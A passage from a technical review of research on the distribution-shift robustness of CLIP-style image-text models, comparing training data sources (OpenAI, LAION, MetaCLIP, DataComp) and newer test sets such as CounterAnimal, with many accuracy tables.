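|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ImageNet labels | 82.1 | 41.0 | 44.1 | 21.6 |
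| dino.txt | 81.6 | 88.8 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 80.4 | 93.2 | 78.5 | 82.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 84.4 | 84.3 |

At nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, dino.txt beats the ordinary network by 48 points on renditions and 30 on ObjectNet. This is about the size of the advantage that made CLIP famous, but dino.txt's image features came from a model trained without captions.

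Linear probes understated this robustness. In Siméoni and colleagues' tests, a DINOv2 model of the same size scored 79.1% on ImageNet-R and 64.7% on ObjectNet with a linear probe. With the text encoder, the scores are nearly 10 points higher on both, even though the probe used larger images. OpenAI's CLIP also lost accuracy on both datasets when tested with a probe.

Image-text models keep an advantage in this test. EVA-02-CLIP is 1.2 points less accurate than dino.txt on ImageNet but about 4 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues report that a DINOv3 ViT-L with an attached text encoder did better than dino.txt on every test but was slightly behind SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder overall. Captions or differences in the training images may explain the remaining gap, since these models learned from different collections and DINOv2's consisted mostly of images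 similar to ImageNet's.

The dino.txt model also uses language, because its text encoder learned from captioned images. Those images may well have included drawings, which could have taught the encoder where drawings fall among DINOv2's features. The result shows that image features learned without text can support a robust classifier, but not that the classifier itself can do without text. NoCLIP and the label models trained on varied images are better evidence that it can.

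Fan and colleagues mention using LiT to test their models zero-shot, but they left it out because their study was about training without language. One could attach text encoders to Web-DINO and to the image encoder of its CLIP counterpart, then test both on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. This would compare models pretrained on the same 2 billion images, without the ImageNet probe.

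## Later image-text models trained on filtered data

Most of the controlled experiments used 15 million image-text pairs or fewer. Since 2021, several groups have trained CLIP models on hundreds of millions or billions of pairs. They all filtered these pairs from much larger web crawls, but by different methods. Comparing their models shows whether the source of the training images still matters at this scale, though few groups changed one factor at a time.

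### LAION against OpenAI's data

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) applied LAION-400M's method of CLIP-score filtering to about 50 billion images. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with a threshold of 0.28 for English pairs, and a multilingual version with a threshold of 0.26 for other languages. The filter removed about 90% of the images, leaving 5.85 billion pairs. The 2.32 billion English pairs are known as LAION-2B.

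They then used the open training code OpenCLIP to train the same image encoders that OpenAI had used, on LAION-400M and in two cases on LAION-2B. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. The last column gives effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in percentage points, measured against the trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted. The bottom row is the ResNet-101 from OpenAI's original comparison.

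| Image encoder | Training data | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | Effective robustness, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 63.3 | 56.0 | 69.4 | 42.3 | 44.2 | 5.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 62.9 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 65.7 | 57.4 | 75.9 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 | 55.3 | 6.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 67.0 | 59.6 | 77.9 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 5.5 |
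| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 75.6 | 69.8 | 87.9 | 59.6 | 69.0 | 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.8 | 65.4 | 84.7 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 5.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 76.2 | 64.3 | 37.7 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 0.1 |

CLIP's robustness also appears in models trained on public data. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B is slightly less accurate than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet, but 38 points more accurate on sketches and 33 points on ObjectNet.

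Models trained on the two sources also do well on different test sets. The ViT-L/14 models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-2B differ by only 0.4 points on ImageNet, but the LAION model scores 3.7 points higher on sketches and 3.5 points lower on ObjectNet. LAION's lead on sketches is larger with the smallest encoder, at 7.1 points for LAION-400M. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern across six web sources, and the datasets here have about 30 to 150 times as many pairs.

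LAION's ViT-B/32, the smallest encoder, is more accurate on sketches than the OpenAI model that filtered its training data, although the two have almost the same ImageNet accuracy. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem about filtering, which implies that LAION's models can't be more robust than that OpenAI model. The theorem's assumption about the raw data probably fails for sketches, because unfiltered Common Crawl pairs already contain more drawings than OpenAI's data. On ImageNetV2, LAION's models are slightly less robust than OpenAI's, which agrees with the theorem.

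### More images from the same source

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, separately varied the size of the encoder, the number of LAION pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the length of training (about 3, 13 or 34 billion examples). With training fixed at 34 billion examples, the ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.3% with 80 million pairs to 69.0% with 400 million and 70.2% with 2 billion.

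The table compares the effective robustness of several models whose ImageNet accuracy is between 61% and 65%. The fifth column gives each model's average accuracy on the five shifted sets, and the last shows how far that average is above or below Crabbé and colleagues' trend line.

| Encoder | LAION pairs | Examples seen | ImageNet | Shifted average | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
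| ViT-B/16 | 80 million | 34 billion | 61.3 | 49.3 | 25.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 3 billion | 61.8 | 48.1 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 13 billion | 62.5 | 48.8 | 23.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 13 billion | 63.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 34 billion | 64.1 | 50.1 | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80 million | 13 billion | 64.0 | 52.2 | 26.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80 million | 34 billion | 64.8 | 54.2 | 27.8 |

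Training on 25 times as many LAION images did not raise effective robustness. The two ViT-B/16 models have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and the one trained on the smaller set is slightly more robust. Miller and colleagues had shown on CIFAR-10 that training on a random subset of the data leaves a model on the same trend line. These results extend that finding to billions of web images.

The last two rows of the table fit the pattern less well. The largest encoder is 2 to 4 points more robust than ViT-B/32 models with about the same accuracy, and extra training raised its shifted average by 2.0 points but its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.9. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024) reports similar exceptions in models trained on up to 3.4 billion English pairs from WebLI. At equal ImageNet accuracy, larger Vision Transformers did better on most shifted sets. Doubling the training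 of a ViT-B/32 on 25 million pairs from 16 to 32 epochs did not improve ImageNet accuracy but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A model's size and training length can therefore move it a few points off its line, but these effects are small next to the 23 points or more that separate every LAION model in the table from ordinary ImageNet models.

Cherti and colleagues also checked whether duplicates of the test images inflated the results. A simple image-matching program found copies of 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.80% of ImageNet-R in LAION-400M, though it sometimes mistook pictures with plain backgrounds for copies. They removed those images from the tests and tested their ViT-H/14 model again. Accuracy went from 66.57% to 66.59% on sketches and from 89.32% to 89.21% on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a larger effect from their deletions, probably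 because they removed similar images as well as copies.

### How fast each source pays off

The choice of source also affects how much a larger model gains. Cherti and colleagues fitted the formula

E = β C^α

where E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and β and α are fitted constants. A more negative α means that error falls faster. For the shifted sets, α was −0.24 for OpenAI's models and −0.13 for LAION's. Ten times as much computation would therefore cut OpenAI's error to 58% of its former value, but LAION's only to 74%. On ImageNet the figures are 69% and 78%. In the first table, OpenAI's and LAION-400M's models are level on ObjectNet with the smallest encoder, but OpenAI's leads by 9 points with the largest.

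LAION's models improved faster than OpenAI's at finding the right image for a caption. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data cause both differences, because the encoders are the same and the training recipes are nearly identical. They used larger batches than OpenAI, but changing the batch size altered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points in their tests. But OpenAI's training data are private, and the researchers had only a few OpenAI models to fit a curve to, so the exact exponents deserve little weight.

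They offer a plausible explanation. Filtering by CLIP score favours captions that closely match their images, which should help with retrieval. OpenAI's way of collecting pairs may have produced data that suit ImageNet, because its search terms included every WordNet category and therefore all of ImageNet's classes.

Models pre-trained on different data still differ after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Two fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models, one pre-trained on OpenAI's data and the other on LAION-2B, scored 85.3% and 85.5% on ImageNet, respectively. OpenAI's model scored 5.7 points higher on ImageNet-A, while the LAION model scored 4.5 points higher on sketches and 2.7 points higher on renditions.

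### Visual factors and training source

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared 83 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. Of the CLIP models, 51 were zero-shot and 32 had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested the models on ImageNet-X instead of the shifted sets. ImageNet-X labels ImageNet's validation images with what is unusual about each one, such as the object's pose, its size or the background. For each factor, they plotted accuracy on the affected images against accuracy on the whole set and measured how far each model was above or below the trend.

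CLIP models were more robust than the others on six of the ten factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects smaller or larger than usual. They were about the same on background and worse on pose and on objects only partly in view. The pose result contrasts with CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet, which also rotates objects. But ImageNet-X's images come from ImageNet, so an ordinary classifier has trained on similar photographs, including ones with unusual poses, and can score well without coping with unfamiliar pictures.

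Among the zero-shot models, those trained on LAION and those trained on OpenAI's data formed separate trends on each factor. The LAION models were more robust on shape, and the OpenAI models were more robust on background and pose. This matches the results on the shifted sets, where the LAION models lead on sketches, which show little but shape, and the OpenAI models lead on ObjectNet, which varies background and viewpoint. Many of the models are the same OpenCLIP releases, so the agreement comes from a different kind of test, not from new training runs. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs shared one trend. Using fewer prompt templates lowered accuracy without moving models off the trend for the factor tested, as Fang and colleagues had found for the shifted sets.

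Tu and colleagues also tested images that give one object the texture of another. CLIP models classified these images by shape more often than the other groups of models did, and fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this preference. Tu and colleagues speculate that the preference comes from training on matching images with text. If so, the objective would explain some of what most experiments attribute to the data. Their comparison can't confirm this, since the CLIP models differed from the classifiers in both objective and training data.

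### Balancing by query terms

LAION's dependence on an OpenAI model makes it hard to say what OpenAI's own data selection contributed. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) rebuilt that selection without using any CLIP model, a method they call MetaCLIP. They reconstructed OpenAI's 500,000 search terms from WordNet and from words, word pairs and article titles in the English Wikipedia. They then kept the English pairs in their Common Crawl pool whose text contained at least one of these terms, about half of the English pairs.

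This left 1.6 billion pairs, very unevenly spread. Some 114,000 terms matched nothing, while 16,000 terms accounted for 94.5% of all matches. "Photo" alone matched 54 million texts. Xu and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per term by random sampling. If n is the number of texts that a term matches and t is the limit, the term selects each of its pairs with probability

p = min(1, t/n)

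and the method keeps a pair if at least one of its terms selects it. With t = 20,000, the caption "photo 1" has a chance of about 0.08%, because both of its terms are extremely common. If "drake" had 40,000 matches (an invented figure), "photo of a drake" would have a chance of about 50%, nearly all of it due to "drake". A caption with any term that has fewer than 20,000 matches always stays.

They trained a ViT-B/32 on each version of the data for 12.8 billion examples, using OpenAI's settings. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

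| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pairs, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
| Raw web pairs, English | 400 million | 57.4 |
| Matched to the terms, unbalanced | 400 million | 60.8 |
| Matched to the terms, unbalanced | 1.6 billion | 61.9 |
| Matched, at most 20,000 per term | 400 million | 65.5 |
| The same limit, larger pool | 1 billion | 67.3 |
| OpenAI's data | 400 million | 63.4 |

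Balancing added 4.7 points with the number of pairs held at 400 million. Using all 1.6 billion matched pairs without balancing added only 1.1 points. The discarded pairs mostly covered subjects that were already common in the data, so removing them did little harm and left more of the training for rare subjects.

This experiment isolates the effect of the data unusually well, but it measures only accuracy on ImageNet, not robustness. Results on other tasks show the effect of the data source more clearly. With a ViT-L/14, average accuracy over 26 tasks was 65.7% for OpenAI's data, 64.5% for LAION-400M and 67.1% for MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs. The differences on single tasks were far larger. In the same order, accuracy was 77.8%, 89.5% and 84.7% at recognising car models, and 31.3%, 24.7% and 40.4% at recognising aircraft.

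Accuracy depended on the crawl as well as on the rule for selecting pairs from it. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to DataComp's unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion pairs, a ViT-B/32 trained on one billion selected pairs reached 65.4% on ImageNet, no better than one trained on 400 million pairs from their own crawl. They suspect that DataComp's crawler had already excluded good pages, for instance by collecting only image addresses that begin with "http".

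When Jose and colleagues built the training set for dino.txt, they argued that matching terms in the captions can't balance what the images show if the captions describe them badly. They therefore balanced the images as well, by sampling from clusters as Siméoni and colleagues later did for DINOv3.

### Filtering contests and learned filters

DataComp is a contest in choosing training data. Entrants receive the same pool of image-text pairs from the web and the same training code, and decide only which pairs to keep. The organisers score the resulting CLIP models on 38 tasks, including shifted versions of ImageNet. Because the model and the training stay fixed, differences in the scores must come from the data, whose effect was the hardest to isolate in OpenAI's original result.

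Models trained on data that win such a contest still have the usual effective robustness. Zhao and colleagues trained a ViT-L with CLIP's ordinary loss on 12.8 billion DataComp examples. It was nearly 4 points more accurate on ImageNet than the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, but both were about equally far above the ImageNetV2 trend line. The better-filtered data seem to have moved the model further up a similar line, though this comparison doesn't cover accuracy on drawings or unusual viewpoints.

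Data filtering networks extend this approach by using a model trained specifically to select which image-text pairs to keep, rather than a general-purpose CLIP model. This removes the dependence on OpenAI's model, but the preferences of whoever chose the filter's training data then shape the collection.

Filtering too strictly can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues scored WebLI's 3.4 billion image-text pairs by how well image and text matched, and trained models on the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One pass through the best 40% gave higher ImageNet accuracy than one pass through everything, with less than half the training. When they equalised the number of examples, the best 40% still gave the highest accuracy, ahead of the best 20%. They don't report how the filtered models did on shifted images, so it is unclear whether a strict filter removes unusual pictures along with bad captions. Drawings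 or cluttered scenes might well score lower than clean product photographs.

They also found that, with the number of examples seen during training fixed, a ViT-B/32 did not improve significantly when the dataset grew beyond 400 million pairs. Larger encoders benefited from more data. This fits MetaCLIP's results, where raising the limit per term to 170,000 and the collection to 2.5 billion pairs improved the ViT-B/32 only from 67.3% to 67.6%.

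Image augmentation, which adds little compute to training, also had some effect on robustness. Li and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped and distorted the training images, and the resulting models did better on sketches and renditions than models trained without augmentation at equal ImageNet accuracy. Augmentation gives the encoder versions of a photograph that the data source doesn't contain, so it could be seen as a small change in the training distribution. SLIP, which adds SimCLR's loss to CLIP's, gave no such benefit at equal accuracy.

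### The models of 2025

The newest image-text models are much more accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, but they are poor evidence about causes because each differs from it in its data and in several other ways. Google's SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss, adds a captioning objective, image-only objectives and a method of choosing examples during training, and learns from text in many languages. Meta's Perception Encoder raises the image resolution in stages, changes the optimiser, batch size and augmentation, and later trains on video with machine-written captions. Meta's MetaCLIP 2 extends balancing to non-English captions and uses larger encoders than OpenAI's.

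SigLIP 2 beat OpenAI's CLIP in Siméoni and colleagues' zero-shot tests, but it could be either further along the same line as OpenAI's models or on a higher one. To tell which, researchers would need several models of different accuracy trained on SigLIP 2's data, and even then the line would reflect both the new objectives and the new data.

Two other results suggest that much of the recent progress in accuracy could come from data alone. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, started from DataComp's pool and changed only which pairs it selected, keeping the standard architecture and CLIP's original loss. It reports higher zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 than SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP and models trained with data filtering networks, at encoder sizes from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14. The company is evaluating its own product, however, and the only distribution shift covered is ImageNetV2,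 the mildest one. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) describes a model trained with an additional 18 million long captions written by another model and a set of edited images. It reached 83.4% on ImageNet, against 83.2% for SigLIP 2 with the same size of encoder and 224-pixel images. Changing the text can evidently still help a little, but a 0.2-point difference on ImageNet doesn't measure robustness.

Multimodal chat models are even further from a controlled test. They usually connect an image encoder, often trained the way CLIP was, to a language model that writes the answer. If such a model recognises a sketch, the reason could be the encoder, the language model's knowledge, the instruction tuning or the wording of the question. These models answer in free text, so their accuracy at choosing among 1,000 class names also depends on how the tester presents the names and scores the replies. Liu and colleagues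 and Fan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the language model the same, but they didn't test their combinations of encoder and language model on the shifted ImageNet sets.

### The language and loss comparisons at scale

There is good evidence from models trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs that changing the data source changes which distribution shifts a model handles well. There is also good evidence that adding more images from the same source mostly moves the model along the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift. There is less evidence about the effects of captions and the loss.

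The comparisons of captions with labels used at most about 15 million images. The larger studies by Huang, Zhao, Fan and their colleagues don't report accuracy on drawings or unusual viewpoints for both sides of their comparisons.

One reason is the compute required. Cherti and colleagues used about 122,500 GPU-hours to train one ViT-L/14 on 34 billion examples from LAION-2B, and more than a million for their whole study. Drawing a trend line for each additional loss or form of supervision requires separate training runs at several sizes.

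MetaCLIP's term matching would make one of the missing experiments easier to set up. It already assigns each of the 400 million pairs to one or more of 500,000 terms, which could serve as labels. A classifier trained to predict these terms, with no text encoder, could be compared on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet with a CLIP model trained on the same images with their captions. If the two fell on the same line, Fang and colleagues' conclusion about captions would hold at OpenAI's scale.

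## Tests that were not built around ImageNet models

Most of the standard shifted test sets target weaknesses that models develop when trained on ImageNet. Training on web images produces different weaknesses, which these tests may miss. CLIP could therefore look robust partly because few people had searched for images it misclassifies.

ImageNet-A is the clearest case of a test built around ImageNet models, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares OpenAI's CLIP models with standard ImageNet models that use the same type of network. The table gives some of its results in per cent.

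| Network | Model | ImageNet | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 35.1 | 22.2 | 35.8 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9 | 60.5 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 22.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 84.2 | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.1 | 50.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9 | 77.8 | 48.5 | 53.5 | 49.4 |

On ImageNet-A, CLIP is 22 points more accurate than the standard model when both are ResNet-50s, but 1 point less accurate when both are ViT-B/16s. On ImageNet-R, its lead is about the same with both architectures. This suggests that ImageNet-A's filter lowers ResNets' scores in particular. The comparison doesn't show exactly by how much, because the standard ViT-B/16 is also 8 points more accurate on ImageNet than the standard ResNet-50, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

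The same pilot benchmark covers seven natural shifts, synthetic changes to images, and images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. CLIP had higher effective robustness than standard models on the natural shifts. On the other tests, its effective robustness was no better, and it was generally less accurate. Some of the lower accuracy is to be expected, because these CLIP models are also less accurate on ImageNet.

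The choice of reference can also favour web-trained models. When Shi and colleagues used their YFCC test set as the only reference instead of ImageNet, the ranking on ImageNetV2 reversed and the ImageNet models looked more robust than the YFCC models. Using both references removed most of the YFCC models' advantage. With ImageNet and a LAION test set as references, the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 5.96 points to zero, partly because those models were used to fit the prediction. But the average also fell for released LAION models that were not used in the fit, from 22.59 points to 1.30, although they kept 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. The LAION models recognise sketches just as well as before, but their accuracy on LAION's own images, which include drawings, now predicts most of their lead. The method needs a test set from each training source, so outside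 researchers can't apply it to OpenAI's models, whose data are private.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP's weaknesses. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, then labelled each remaining picture's background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass or sky.

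Next they classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using the prompt "A photo of" plus the class name and all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy formed the easy group, and those on the background with the lowest formed the hard group. Polar bears, for example, were easy on snow (97.6% correct) and hard on grass (70.9%). The final set, CounterAnimal, has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

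CLIP tends to recognize animals better against the backgrounds it saw more often in training. Wang, Lin and colleagues searched LAION-5B for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The background CLIP handled better was the more common one for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures on snow and one on grass.

They then tested CLIP models with other networks and training data, along with 15 ImageNet classifiers. As on the ImageNet tests, the drop alone is a poor measure of robustness, so a line fitted to the 15 ImageNet models serves as a baseline:

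logit(hard accuracy) = 1.145 × logit(easy accuracy) − 0.945

The last column of the table shows how far each model's hard accuracy is above or below this line, in points. The drops are also in points, and the other figures are in per cent.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Against the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | −9.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | −6.0 |
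| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | −2.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | −1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | +1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | −1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | −2.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | −4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | −1.5 |
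| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | −1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | +1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | +0.3 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these changes of background. The drops in accuracy support this, and CLIP's usual advantage is missing here, but the difference is modest at equal accuracy. The CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and the ImageNet ResNet-50 have almost the same accuracy on both groups. Apart from the ViT-B/32 models, every CLIP model they tested falls between about 4 points below the line and 2 points above it.

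The ViT-B/32 models do worst, probably because the photographs were selected using a ViT-B/32, just as the images in ImageNet-A were selected using ResNet-50 models. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, the drop for the model used in the selection shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

### Model size, data size and data quality

The drop generally shrinks as CLIP models get larger. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it falls from 24.2 points for the ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for the ViT-bigG/14. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs had a much smaller effect, reducing the drop by 0.9 points for the ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for the ViT-L/14. Better-filtered data helped more. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp has a drop of 9.4 points, compared with 16.0 for the one trained on LAION-2B.

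Wang, Lin and colleagues report that larger models and better data still improve effective robustness, but the benefit looks small when measured against the ImageNet line. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp is only 1.3 points closer to the line than the one trained on LAION-2B, and the larger encoders trained on LAION-2B do not improve steadily with size. Most of the smaller drop in accuracy seems to come from higher overall accuracy, which agrees with the results on filtered data and ImageNetV2.

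They also argue that CLIP's objective does not protect models against misleading backgrounds. In a simplified linear model, they prove that if the background nearly always agrees with the caption and is prominent enough, CLIP learns to match the background with the caption and makes many mistakes when the two disagree. To test this, they fine-tuned OpenAI's models on images whose background colour usually matched the object's class. Models fine-tuned with CLIP's loss were no more robust than models fine-tuned with ordinary labels, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object. This is further evidence that the loss has no special benefit for robustness, though the images were artificial.

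### Letting an ImageNet model choose the photographs

Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the two versions, with accuracies in per cent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Easy (I) | Hard (I) | Drop (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 81.7 | 67.6 | 14.1 |
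| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 78.9 | 63.1 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 80.7 | 53.0 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 85.1 | 66.6 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 89.9 | 77.2 | 12.7 |

CLIP models are more robust than ImageNet models on CounterAnimal-I. All 15 ImageNet models have accuracy drops 5 to 12 points larger than on CounterAnimal, while the drops of the two CLIP models in the table barely change. Both datasets use the same animals, photo source and procedure, so the ranking depends on which model was used to pick the hard backgrounds.

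The two selections sometimes matched. Vultures were easiest against the sky and hardest among trees in both versions, but for ostriches the hard background was water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I.

### Whether the background is to blame

Researchers have since questioned whether backgrounds cause the drop on CounterAnimal. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) developed a way to find the part of an image that most affects CLIP's answer. It groups similar patches, hides one group at a time, and measures how much the match between image and text weakens. They then used a segmentation model to check whether the important patches lay on the animal or in the background.

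Their ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method traced only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The two groups also differ in more than background. For example, the flamingos have different poses in the easy and hard photographs.

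*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by isolating the animal before classifying it. The gap between the groups hardly changed for two strong CLIP models, staying at about 10 and 6 points, so background alone can't explain those gaps.

These results don't rule out an effect of the background. If a model gives similar scores to "jaguar" and "cheetah", a grassy background may tip the balance even when the animal supplies most of the evidence, and Agarwal and colleagues' method would probably count that error as a confusion between animals. They also found that CLIP depends on backgrounds. For a new test called COVAR, they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with little or no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may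 come from flaws in the edited images.

The criticism is about what CounterAnimal measures. It doesn't affect the reversal on CounterAnimal-I, which occurs whether the hard photographs differ in background, pose or something else.

*From What to How* (2025) also started from CLIP's own failures, by looking for internal components that contributed unexpectedly to confident predictions. CLIP resisted misleading correlations better than linear classifiers, but it was much worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. An ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't read class names, so there is little reason to include this problem in tests made for such classifiers.

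### Distortions that are rare on the web

LAION-C, the test with six artificial distortions, addresses the same concern for edited images. To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues measured the distance between the CLIP features of LAION's images and those of the test images. It was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older test that uses noise, blur and similar changes.

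They also took a large Vision Transformer that had been trained with CLIP's method on LAION-2B and fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs partly covered by pasted image patches. The distorted images therefore contain enough information for the model to classify most of them, and its earlier low scores came largely from not having been trained on such images.

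LAION-C is less useful for judging what made CLIP robust. Most of the web-trained models in the study had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which changes CLIP's robustness. The test is also hard partly by design, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current models after finding that those models handled simpler ones well.

### How much depends on the pairing

Nguyen and colleagues' theory implies that robustness depends on the combination of training data, reference test and shifted test, and the newer tests support this. CLIP is far ahead of ImageNet models on tests that contain drawings, which ImageNet lacks. It is level or slightly behind on photographs that were hard for a CLIP model, and ahead on photographs selected using an ImageNet model, so no single figure would describe its robustness in all three cases.

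However, CLIP's lead on drawings is many times larger than its deficit on CounterAnimal, where most CLIP models are no more than about 4 points below the ImageNet line. This is probably because web collections contain many ordinary animal photographs as well as drawings. A broad training set suits more tests than a narrow one, which helps people whose pictures resemble those on the web. It offers less assurance for images that are rare both in ImageNet and on the web, such as tumour images.
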